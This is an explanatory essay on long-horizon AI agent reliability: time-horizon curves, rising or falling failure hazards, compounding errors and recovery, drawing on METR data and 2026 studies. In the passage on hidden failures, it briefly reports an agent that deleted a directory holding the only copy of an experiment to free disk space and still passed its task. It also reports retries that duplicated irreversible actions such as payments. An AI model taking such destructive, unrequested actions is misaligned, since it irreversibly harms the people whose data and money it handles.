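A 50 percent horizon gives a rough estimate of the 80 percent horizon. Across the curves and slopes above, the 80 percent horizon is a tenth to a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 4 to 13 hours for the 40-hour agent. Moss's lower estimates fall outside this range. If METR has published an 80 percent horizon for an agent, it is a better guide than a conversion, but a small difference between two agents' published horizons may come from how the curves were fitted.

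At 98 percent, the level that Kwa mentioned for critical work, the 40-hour agent would have a horizon of 70 minutes under constant hazard, 26 minutes under the log-logistic curve and 7 minutes under the Weibull. Someone who can tolerate one failure in 50 could safely give it hour-long tasks only under the first of these curves. We cannot tell from the published data which curve is right. These horizons also don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

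The faster horizons grow, the less the choice of curve affects forecasts. In 2025, Ord calculated that the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did, assuming constant hazard and a doubling every seven months. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months under constant hazard, 28 under the log-logistic curve and 37 under the Weibull. These delays assume that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. In METR's original data, the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend but has not measured them.

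The curves disagree most about projects far longer than the horizon, such as the harmful 2,000-hour project considered earlier. For the same agent, with its 40-hour horizon, the constant hazard used earlier gives a one in a quadrillion chance of success, the Weibull curve one in 1,400, and the log-logistic curve about 3 percent. METR's data cannot show which figure is closest, because even a week-long task is only a fiftieth as long as such a project. The conclusion that success is nearly impossible therefore depends on assuming a constant hazard, which Ord no longer does.

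## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task

Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard because of Hamilton (2026), whose Weibull fits to METR's data had shape parameters below 1. Hamilton took this to mean that agents get better as a task goes on, and found it "really reassuring" for long unsupervised work. If that is right, an agent that has worked for a few hours without a serious error will probably finish the job. If the hazard rises during a task, the last hours are the most dangerous, and assuming a constant error rate measured on short tasks would underestimate the risk of failure on long ones.

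METR's data alone can't settle whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. To draw a horizon curve, METR compares an agent's results on one-hour tasks with its results on different tasks that take eight hours, so each task appears on the curve at only one length. Nobody checks how the agent was doing one hour into the eight-hour tasks, because the scoring program scores only the finished result.

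### How task differences imitate a falling hazard

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a half-life of 10 hours on the easy ones and 1 hour on the hard ones. The hazard is constant within each group, so the agent's chance of failing in each further hour is 7 percent on an easy task and 50 percent on a hard one. Someone who cannot tell the groups apart sees only the average failure rate across both.

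| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93 percent | 50 percent | 72 percent | 22 percent |
| 2 hours | 87 percent | 25 percent | 56 percent | 16 percent |
| 4 hours | 76 percent | 6 percent | 41 percent | 10 percent |
| 8 hours | 57 percent | 0.4 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |

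The apparent hazard falls by two thirds between one hour and eight, although it doesn't fall within any single task. About a third of the agent's successes at one hour are on hard tasks, but almost none are at eight hours, so the average hazard by then is close to that of the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a shape parameter of 0.63, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

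A tenfold difference in half-life is not extreme. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as a typical task 4.7 times longer. The gap in equivalent length between a task one standard deviation easier than average and one that is one standard deviation harder is about 22-fold. Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans account for some of that spread.

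Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, Proschan (2000) studied air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. Each airplane's system had a constant failure rate, but some airplanes had higher rates than others. As a result, the pooled records seemed to show that the systems became less likely to fail the longer they had been running.

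Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, gave the example of released convicts, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. This could happen even if each person's risk is constant, because those who are incorrigible soon return to prison and drop out of the count, leaving mostly those who have reformed. The average risk can fall even while some individual risks rise. If some marriages are immune to divorce and the rest become more likely to end every year, the overall divorce rate rises at first, then falls as the vulnerable marriages end.

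Ord had already warned in the 2025 half-life essay that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging them would make the hazard seem to decline even if it was constant within each task. Hamilton also conceded that human time and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data. Both still read the Weibull fits as showing that the hazard falls within tasks.

Errors in the human completion times can also flatten the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry expected most of the longest tasks to take less time than recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes a human eight, an agent that completes it will seem unusually reliable on long tasks.

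The explanation makes no difference when predicting success on a task chosen at random from the same mixture. In the example, 29 percent of eight-hour tasks succeed either way. The explanation does matter when someone picks a particular task. An agent used only on the easy group would have a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for the pooled tasks.

It also changes the meaning of the 3 percent chance of success that the log-logistic curve gave a 40-hour agent on a 2,000-hour project. If differences between tasks keep the curve from falling faster, most of that 3 percent comes from a few projects that happen to be very easy for the agent. A harmful project would have to be one of these for the agent to have much chance of completing it.

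### Why a 50 percent horizon is not a coin toss

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at the length of its 50 percent horizon. Near its own horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks METR set it on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of six runs had an even chance of success on every task, all six would agree on only about 3 percent of tasks (2 in 64), but GPT-5's runs agreed on about two thirds.

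The result of one run therefore helps predict the result of the next run on the same task. Suppose the agent has an even chance of succeeding at each task in the mixed third. Its overall success rate is then 50 percent, but its chance of succeeding at a task again is 83 percent after one success and only 17 percent after one failure. An employer who has seen an agent succeed at a particular job several times can rely on it for that job much more than the horizon implies. For the same reason, trying again after a failure helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

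"Always" and "never" describe only the runs METR made. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task would solve it six times in a row about half the time, so some tasks in the "always" third probably have a failure rate above zero.

The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Across 26 models and 228 tasks, Fithian and Nguyen found that repeated runs agreed 83 percent of the time. They would expect 60 percent agreement if the runs were independent, which is high because many tasks were so far above or below a model's horizon that repeated runs would agree anyway. They also doubted that a single difficulty score for each task could explain all of the agreement, since a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

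The two-group agent's runs agree with each other much less often than GPT-5's did. At its pooled horizon of 2.6 hours, six runs would all have the same outcome on 34 percent of tasks. To reach GPT-5's two thirds, the tasks would have to differ more, but with constant hazards, larger differences would also flatten the horizon curve. The data can be used to test whether the real curve is flat enough to match the agreement between runs.

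### Comparing one run with two

Zhao turned this into a test of the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, and the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with a shared shape k. Zhao first proved that a log-logistic horizon curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8 could therefore look exactly the same whether the hazard within tasks falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). A slope above 1 would mean that the hazard rises. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as it usually is in METR's estimates.

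Zhao then compared the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed. With a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk of failure as doing a two-hour task of the same kind once. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of the average. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds in both runs at a one-hour task 56 percent of the time (the average of 0.933² and 0.5²), which is also its success rate in a single run at two-hour tasks.

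If the hazard rises during a task, a two-hour task is riskier than two separate one-hour runs, because its second hour is more dangerous than its first. If the hazard falls, the two-hour task is safer. Researchers can test this by finding how many times longer a task must be for the success rate of a single run to drop to the rate at which two runs of the original length both succeed. In Zhao's model, this factor is 2^(1/k), which is exactly 2 if the hazard is constant, less than 2 if it rises and more than 2 if it falls.

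At the 50 percent horizon, with a slope of 0.8, the chance that both runs succeed would be 33 percent if the risk falls as in the case above, 36 percent if it is constant and 43 percent if it rises. METR's division of GPT-5's tasks into thirds implies about 42 percent if the agent has an even chance of success on the mixed tasks, but these figures are too rough to distinguish the cases.

Zhao applied the test to METR's records of individual runs. On the original task set, the results for the five leading models, all from 2025, were as follows, with Zhao's estimates of 1/k converted into stretches:

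| Model | Stretch (2 means constant hazard) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

All five intervals lie below 2. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against a hazard that stays constant or falls throughout a task, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every point. The conclusion about direction doesn't depend on the Weibull form, because Zhao proved a version of the test that allows the hazard within tasks to follow almost any path.

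Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the same data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría. On average across models, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

Taken literally, the estimates imply that accumulated risk rises very steeply with task length. GPT-5's implies that doubling the length of a task multiplies the accumulated risk by almost ten. If it had a 90 percent chance of completing the first hour of a task, it would have only a 36 percent chance of completing two hours, compared with 81 percent if the hazard were constant. Something other than the hazard within tasks may be responsible for a jump that large.

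### What the result assumes

Zhao's test requires runs at the same task to be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault ruins them all, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task. This extra agreement makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore based the main result on pairs of runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart. This removes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of faults that last longer. The remaining correlation between runs would have to be large, at least 0.57, to bring any of the five estimates back to a constant hazard. Zhao's direct measurement of the correlation within batches was too imprecise to rule out a correlation that large.

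The comparison also assumes that task difficulty varies by the same amount at every length. METR's set mixes tasks from several sources, and the tasks that take seconds have little in common with the ones that take days. If difficulty varies more among long tasks than among short ones, the comparison can mislead in either direction. It can also mislead if METR reran some kinds of task more often than others. Zhao calculated that a constant hazard can look like a falling one when harder, longer tasks get more reruns.

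The estimates also rely on METR's log-logistic curve. When Zhao dropped it and assumed only that success rates fall as tasks get longer, every interval widened to include a constant hazard. Random errors in the human times matter less, because they would usually push the estimates toward a falling hazard and make a rising one harder to find.

The interpretation depends most on the assumption that a long task behaves like a longer stretch of a short one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it can't be tested with METR's data. METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a trading program differs from a series of its 56-minute data-conversion tasks because it requires knowledge that they do not, and an agent without that knowledge struggles from the first minute.

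Without the prefix assumption, Zhao's result means only that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. This could happen because errors accumulate late in a run or because long tasks require more skill from the start, and METR's data fit both explanations. The estimates are steep enough that the second is probably at least part of the explanation, since few people would expect the risk of failure in the second hour of an ordinary job to be nine times that in the first.

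The results from METR's enlarged task set are inconclusive. With all pairs of runs included, nine of the ten leading models had intervals consistent only with a rising hazard. But only five of the ten had enough runs in different batches for the safer comparison, and three of those five had intervals that excluded a constant hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had an interval that excluded a constant hazard. The same was true of the six models that Zhao could test on the remaining tasks, whose lengths are estimates.

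Splitting the tasks leaves fewer in each part, which widens the intervals, but the middle estimates also moved. Across all the models that Zhao could analyze, the median stretch was 1.58 on the full set, 1.72 on the timed tasks and 1.97 on the estimated ones, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. Zhao suggests that differences in the kinds of task or errors in the human times may be the cause, but could not confirm either. The two sets share 155 tasks, so agreement between them would not have been independent confirmation.

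The evidence for a falling hazard is weaker still. No model had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard in any of the analyses that Zhao counted as formal evidence, on either task set. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, not proof that there is none. Still, the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on rests on the shape of the horizon curve, which cannot support it.

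### An experiment that would decide

Zhao proposes testing an agent on the same task at several lengths. Researchers could take an eight-hour task, cut it off at the points a human would reach after one, two and four hours, and write a test for what should be finished at each point. They would run the agent many times on every version. If it succeeds on 90 percent of runs of the one-hour version and the hazard is constant, it should succeed on 81 percent at two hours, 66 percent at four and 43 percent at eight. Lower success rates would mean that the hazard rises during the task, and higher rates would mean that it falls. Differences between tasks could not produce the result, because every version comes from the same task.

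The experiment would need many runs. With 100 runs of the one-hour version, the measured 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points, which gives an eight-hour prediction of 33 to 56 percent within one standard error. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to 39 to 47 percent. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many tasks, since the hazard may rise in some and fall in others.

It is hard to tell after an hour whether an agent is still on course. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which failures tended to begin early but show symptoms late. A test at one hour could therefore pass work that already contains a fatal mistake, and the risk of failure would seem to rise later, when the symptoms appeared. Tests would need to check whether the unfinished work can still lead to a correct result, as well as whether it looks right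 so far.

Watching ordinary runs for signs of trouble is an unreliable way to predict failure early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that methods for predicting failure partway through a run get most of their apparent accuracy from comparing different tasks. Early on, they do little better than chance at distinguishing the failing run from others at the same task. They may mostly be detecting which tasks are hard.

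Even a clear rise in the risk of failure across the versions of one task would leave the cause uncertain, because the later part of the job might just be harder. Zhao suggests planting errors in some of the runs. If agents do worse on the same remaining work after a planted error, earlier mistakes are raising the risk of later ones.

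## How one error makes the next more likely

The formula p^n assumes that a mistake at step 10 does not affect the chance of a mistake at step 11. Agents often break this assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which a tool call that departed from the usual sequence was associated with a rise of 22.7 percentage points in the chance that the next call would also depart from it, after controlling for the model and the task. It also cites an early GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Edits that fail once are probably harder, so the first failure may not have caused the lower success rate.

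When one error makes later errors more likely, an agent is less likely to complete tasks that allow some errors. Suppose a 100-step task can be completed with one error but not two, and an agent starts with a 1 percent chance of error per step. If errors are independent, the agent completes the task 74 percent of the time. If its first error raises its error rate to 10 percent for the rest of the run, it completes the task only 41 percent of the time. The chance of a run with no errors is 37 percent in both cases, because the error rate changes only after the first error.

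### Copying an expert

Long before language models became agents, researchers in imitation learning worked out why one error might lead to another. Imitation learning trains a system to act as an expert would. The training examples come from the expert's own performance, so they rarely include the situations that follow a bad mistake. A program that learns steering from a good driver gets few examples of how to steer from the edge of a ditch, so once it drifts there, it is more likely to err again.

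Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

In a task of T steps, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. A mistake can at worst spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, so the average number of spoiled steps is at most about T²ε. With an error rate of one in 10,000, independent errors that each spoil one step would spoil an average of 0.01 steps in a 100-step task and 0.1 in a 1,000-step task. The T²ε limit is 1 step for the shorter task and 100 for the longer one.

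The squared term is an upper bound, and many tasks stay far below it, but in some cases mistakes do grow this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By this formula, a program that errs 1 percent of the time when it sees the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes over 100 steps when it has to rely on its own previous answers.

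### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would take. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The learner therefore gets examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

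With this method the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert for help during training.

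Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, however many laps it studied, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on an expert's examples often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

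Language models also start by imitating people, learning to predict text that people have written. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. Like DAgger, this exposes the agent to situations its own mistakes create, although it usually supplies a score instead of an expert's correction. The squared limit for pure imitation therefore does not directly apply to today's agents.

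Reinforcement learning only helps with the situations that come up in training, and a faulty setup can distort which situations those are. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a campaign in which 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history failed because of a wrong setting. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Training on such runs can teach an agent to cope with needless memory loss when it should be learning the task.

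### Errors planted in the record

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

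All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first. At a steady 99 percent accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Earlier errors cannot explain this shortfall, because only the turns before the first error are counted.

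Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' past answers with an invented record, varied the share of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the record's length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they called self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and a mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

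Length alone had little effect on larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or each turn may have started fresh because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and the models did not refer back to their old answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, but these models lacked that training and also kept their earlier reasoning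 in the record, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Self-conditioning in this form is probably weaker in the best agents of late 2026, which reason before they act. How much it matters in realistic work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent tests and judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively whether a step in such runs is correct.

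Small models also tend to repeat a command that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes 83 percent of this effect to the wording of the failed command, which stays in the record where the model can copy it. Deleting the failed attempt does not solve the problem, because it restores the exact record that led to the mistake.

### Errors left in the world

Agents' mistakes also change files and databases, which the running-sum task did not have. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the record and the world separately. They stopped agents at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value in a planning puzzle, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new models got 50 percent of the next few items right with the record unchanged, but 44 percent when the researchers falsified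 it to show the correct value as already saved. A truthful note about the error and the correct value raised the score to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an empty note. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the note gave the correct value for an item that was usually among those scored.

Errors in the world do more harm in software work. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chains of about three related bugs to fix in the same program:

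| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed | Whole chains fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code with correct fixes for the earlier bugs | 58.9 percent | 20.0 percent |
| Code with the agent's own earlier fixes | 36.5 percent | 17.0 percent |

Letting the agent also keep its record of the earlier work made almost no difference (it fixed 36.9 percent of bugs), so most of the damage came from the code. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, and a later fix to two of those files failed all eight of its tests. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the basic setup, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code.

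When agents started from their own code instead of correct code, their success on single bugs fell from 58.9 to 36.5 percent, but their success on whole three-bug chains fell only from 20 to 17 percent. If each fix were independent, the chain rate would have matched the prediction in both cases, but it did so only with correct code (0.589³, or 20 percent). With their own code, agents fixed far more chains than the predicted 5 percent (0.365³), because an agent that fixes the early bugs properly has sound code to build on, while one that fails early tends to fail again.

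The damage accumulates over longer projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop seven real programs through 98 milestones in all. Scores exceeded 80 percent when agents attempted each milestone separately, but the best agent scored only 38 percent when it had to build on its own work. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke existing ones faster than they could repair them, and development eventually stalled.

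*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, found that resetting the agent's working environment helped when its earlier work was poor and hurt when that work was good.

### How far success falls over longer runs

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes that success declines geometrically, as p^n predicts, and that every agent will therefore eventually collapse. The study tested nine models on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In the task most like real agent work, the model followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. The longest chain had 16 links. Four of the stronger models had these success rates:

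| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 percent | 93 percent | 67 percent | 0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 percent | 100 percent | 87 percent | 13 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent | 27 percent |

These results are worse than p^n predicts. A model that completes 87 percent of 8-link chains should complete about 76 percent of 16-link chains, but Qwen2.5-72B completed 13 percent. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Earlier mistakes probably cause some of this fall, since a wrong balance in a ledger makes later balances wrong even if the model does every new sum correctly.

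The study cannot support a general law. Its models were small or old by late 2026, and agents that complete week-long tasks must get through far more than 16 steps. Its forecasts also contradict its own formula. From an average accuracy of 61 percent per step, Mittal projects 42 percent success at 8 steps and 24 percent at 100. Raising 0.61 to the number of steps, as the formula requires, gives about 2 percent at 8 steps and practically zero at 100.

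Another comparison, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), found large differences between models. The ten models it tested completed an average of 76.3 percent of short tasks and 52.1 percent of very long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks, so compounding alone would predict 33 percent on tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22 percent. The three strongest models completed at least 79 percent of the very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

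### Errors, length or harder work

Accuracy can decline over a long run because of earlier errors, the length of the record, or harder late steps. Length alone can cause a decline. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate in long chains of reasoning as rising by about 0.1 percentage points with every step. Even if the rate started at zero and earlier errors did not make later ones more likely, the chance of a flawless run would fall below one half at step 37.

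Mittal argues that length is not the main cause, because success fell faster when the models were given a shortened record. But shortening a record also removes information the model may need. Sinha and colleagues found that showing models just the last few turns helped in the running-sum task, where only the latest total mattered.

The three causes are easier to separate when researchers score different parts of each step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 entries. For each entry, the model had to number it, add two figures, and say whether its code had appeared before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its addition stayed roughly as accurate throughout. But errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

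Errors rose partly because the task got harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 entries earlier could only turn up late in the run, and the model often missed them. It was no more likely to miss repeats from 5 or 40 entries back in the second half than in the first. But it also began to mistake new codes for old ones, which happened once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Either the longer record or the larger number of old codes could explain this, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

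When Serval inserted a count that was ten too high, the model kept counting from it in all 20 runs. This was one error carried forward, whereas Sinha and colleagues measured new errors. Irrelevant text before each entry also made the model lose count at some point in every run. That text lengthened the prompt by only about 14 percent at step 100, so the kind of text in the record evidently mattered more than the amount.

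In *Beyond pass@1*, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on very long ones. The paper takes this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but it could equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the start.

Peng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's success rate on each stage from a correct starting point, multiplying those rates, and comparing the product with its success rate on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four about 41 percent of the time. If it manages only 10 percent, compounding alone cannot explain the result. Researchers could then repeat the task with a shortened record, and again with the agent's earlier mistakes in the code fixed, to see which change brings its success rate up to the predicted 41 percent.

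## Noticing and undoing errors

The formula p^n treats every error as permanent, but agents repair some of theirs. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking up flights. It clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" there, recognized the problem a step later and went back to the airline's page. The mistake added a few steps and did no further harm. If agents repaired most of their errors this way, a run could contain many mistakes and still succeed.

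To recover from an error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step where it went wrong, and undo the effects. Suppose an agent has built a report on last year's sales figures and notices that the total looks too low. It then has to trace the total back to a file it opened 30 steps earlier and redo every table and chart that used the file. An agent that succeeded at each of these three tasks 80 percent of the time would repair only about half of its errors (0.8³, or 51 percent).

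### Effects that an agent cannot undo

An agent can put back a line of code it deleted, but it cannot unsend an email, and if it asks for a payment to be returned, the recipient may refuse. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not reverse these effects, because the message or money has already gone.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even do new damage, because the agent may repeat an action it has already taken, such as a payment, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key. In UndoBench, a test cited in the paper, simply trying again after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials.

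Some changes are reversible but hard to see. A hidden settings file may have changed even though the screen looks the same as before. To test whether agents had really returned to an earlier state, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, replayed the rest of a run known to succeed. If the same actions no longer led to the right result, the agent had not recovered. Agents seldom went back to an earlier state on their own. When the researchers told them which state to restore, the agents' success rate rose more than tenfold.

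Irreversible actions seem to be rare in everyday use. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found most agent actions to be low-risk and reversible. The wiki jc-aiwiki puts the irreversible share at 0.8 percent of tool calls, giving an email to a customer as an example. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one such action. Most of these actions are presumably what the user wanted, but an agent cannot undo the ones it gets wrong.

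An agent can also do permanent damage in a run that counts as a success. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and three quarters of those actions were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task and received a passing score.

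### A model with three states

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At any moment an agent is working, in error but able to recover, or failed. Three probabilities govern each step:

- q, the chance that a working agent makes an error
- r, the chance that an agent in error repairs it and goes back to working
- b, the chance that an agent in error fails for good

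An agent in error stays in error until it repairs the error or fails, and a failed agent stays failed. The paper sets q at 0.03 and b at 0.05 as an illustration. The error rate is realistic for some work. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use.

With those values, survival depends heavily on r:

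| Chance of repair per step (r) | Share of errors eventually repaired | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps | Steps until half of runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 11 percent | 44 |
| 0.05 | 50 percent | 31 percent | 63 |
| 0.10 | 67 percent | 44 percent | 85 |
| 0.25 | 83 percent | 64 percent | 153 |
| 0.45 | 90 percent | 76 percent | 245 |
| 0.95 | 95 percent | 87 percent | 476 |

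When r is 0, 5 percent of runs are still free of errors after 100 steps, which matches p^n (0.97^100). Another 6 percent contain an error that has not yet caused a failure. When r is 0.25, 58 percent of runs are free of errors after 100 steps, and 6 percent contain an error that has not yet caused a failure.

Each error ends in either repair or failure, so the agent eventually repairs a share r/(r + b) of its errors, and the rest are fatal. When r is 0.25, one error in six is fatal, so the agent makes a fatal error in about 0.5 percent of its steps (0.03 × 1/6). Putting 0.995 into p^n gives a 61 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, close to the exact figure of 64 percent. The formula still works if p stands for the chance of completing a step without making a fatal error.

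If an agent repairs a share c of its errors, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c). Repairing half of them doubles the length. Raising the share from 90 to 95 percent also doubles it, so small improvements matter most when recovery is already good. The chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly.

Errors that linger also make the hazard, the chance of failing in the next step, rise during a run. Without repair, the hazard grows from 1.1 percent after 10 steps to 2.5 percent after 50, because a growing share of the surviving runs contain an error. When r is 0.25, it levels off at just under 0.5 percent within about ten steps. Slow recovery is therefore one possible reason for the rising hazard that Zhao's estimates suggested.

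The three-state model leaves out errors that are immediately fatal. Suppose one error in ten cannot be undone. Even if the agent immediately repaired all the others, it would make a fatal error in 0.3 percent of steps and complete 100 steps without one only 74 percent of the time. To raise that figure, the agent would have to make fewer irreversible errors, because better recovery could not help.

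### How often agents recover

Duan and colleagues measured recovery in both successful and unsuccessful runs. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two AI models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. Agents repaired 55 percent of their errors in desktop tasks and 33 percent on websites. By the formula above, this would let them complete tasks about 2.2 times as long on the desktop, and 1.5 times as long on websites, as they could without recovery.

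Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the longest took 78. The three-state model, which gives an old error the same chance of repair as a new one, therefore probably overestimates that chance for errors that survive the first few steps.

Repairing only some of the errors in a run did not help. Agents completed the task in 60 percent of runs where they repaired every error, 18 percent where they repaired some, and 21 percent where they repaired none. One remaining error was often enough to make the task fail, as assumed in the compounding argument. Fully repaired runs may also have been easier or contained fewer errors, so repair probably does not explain the whole difference.

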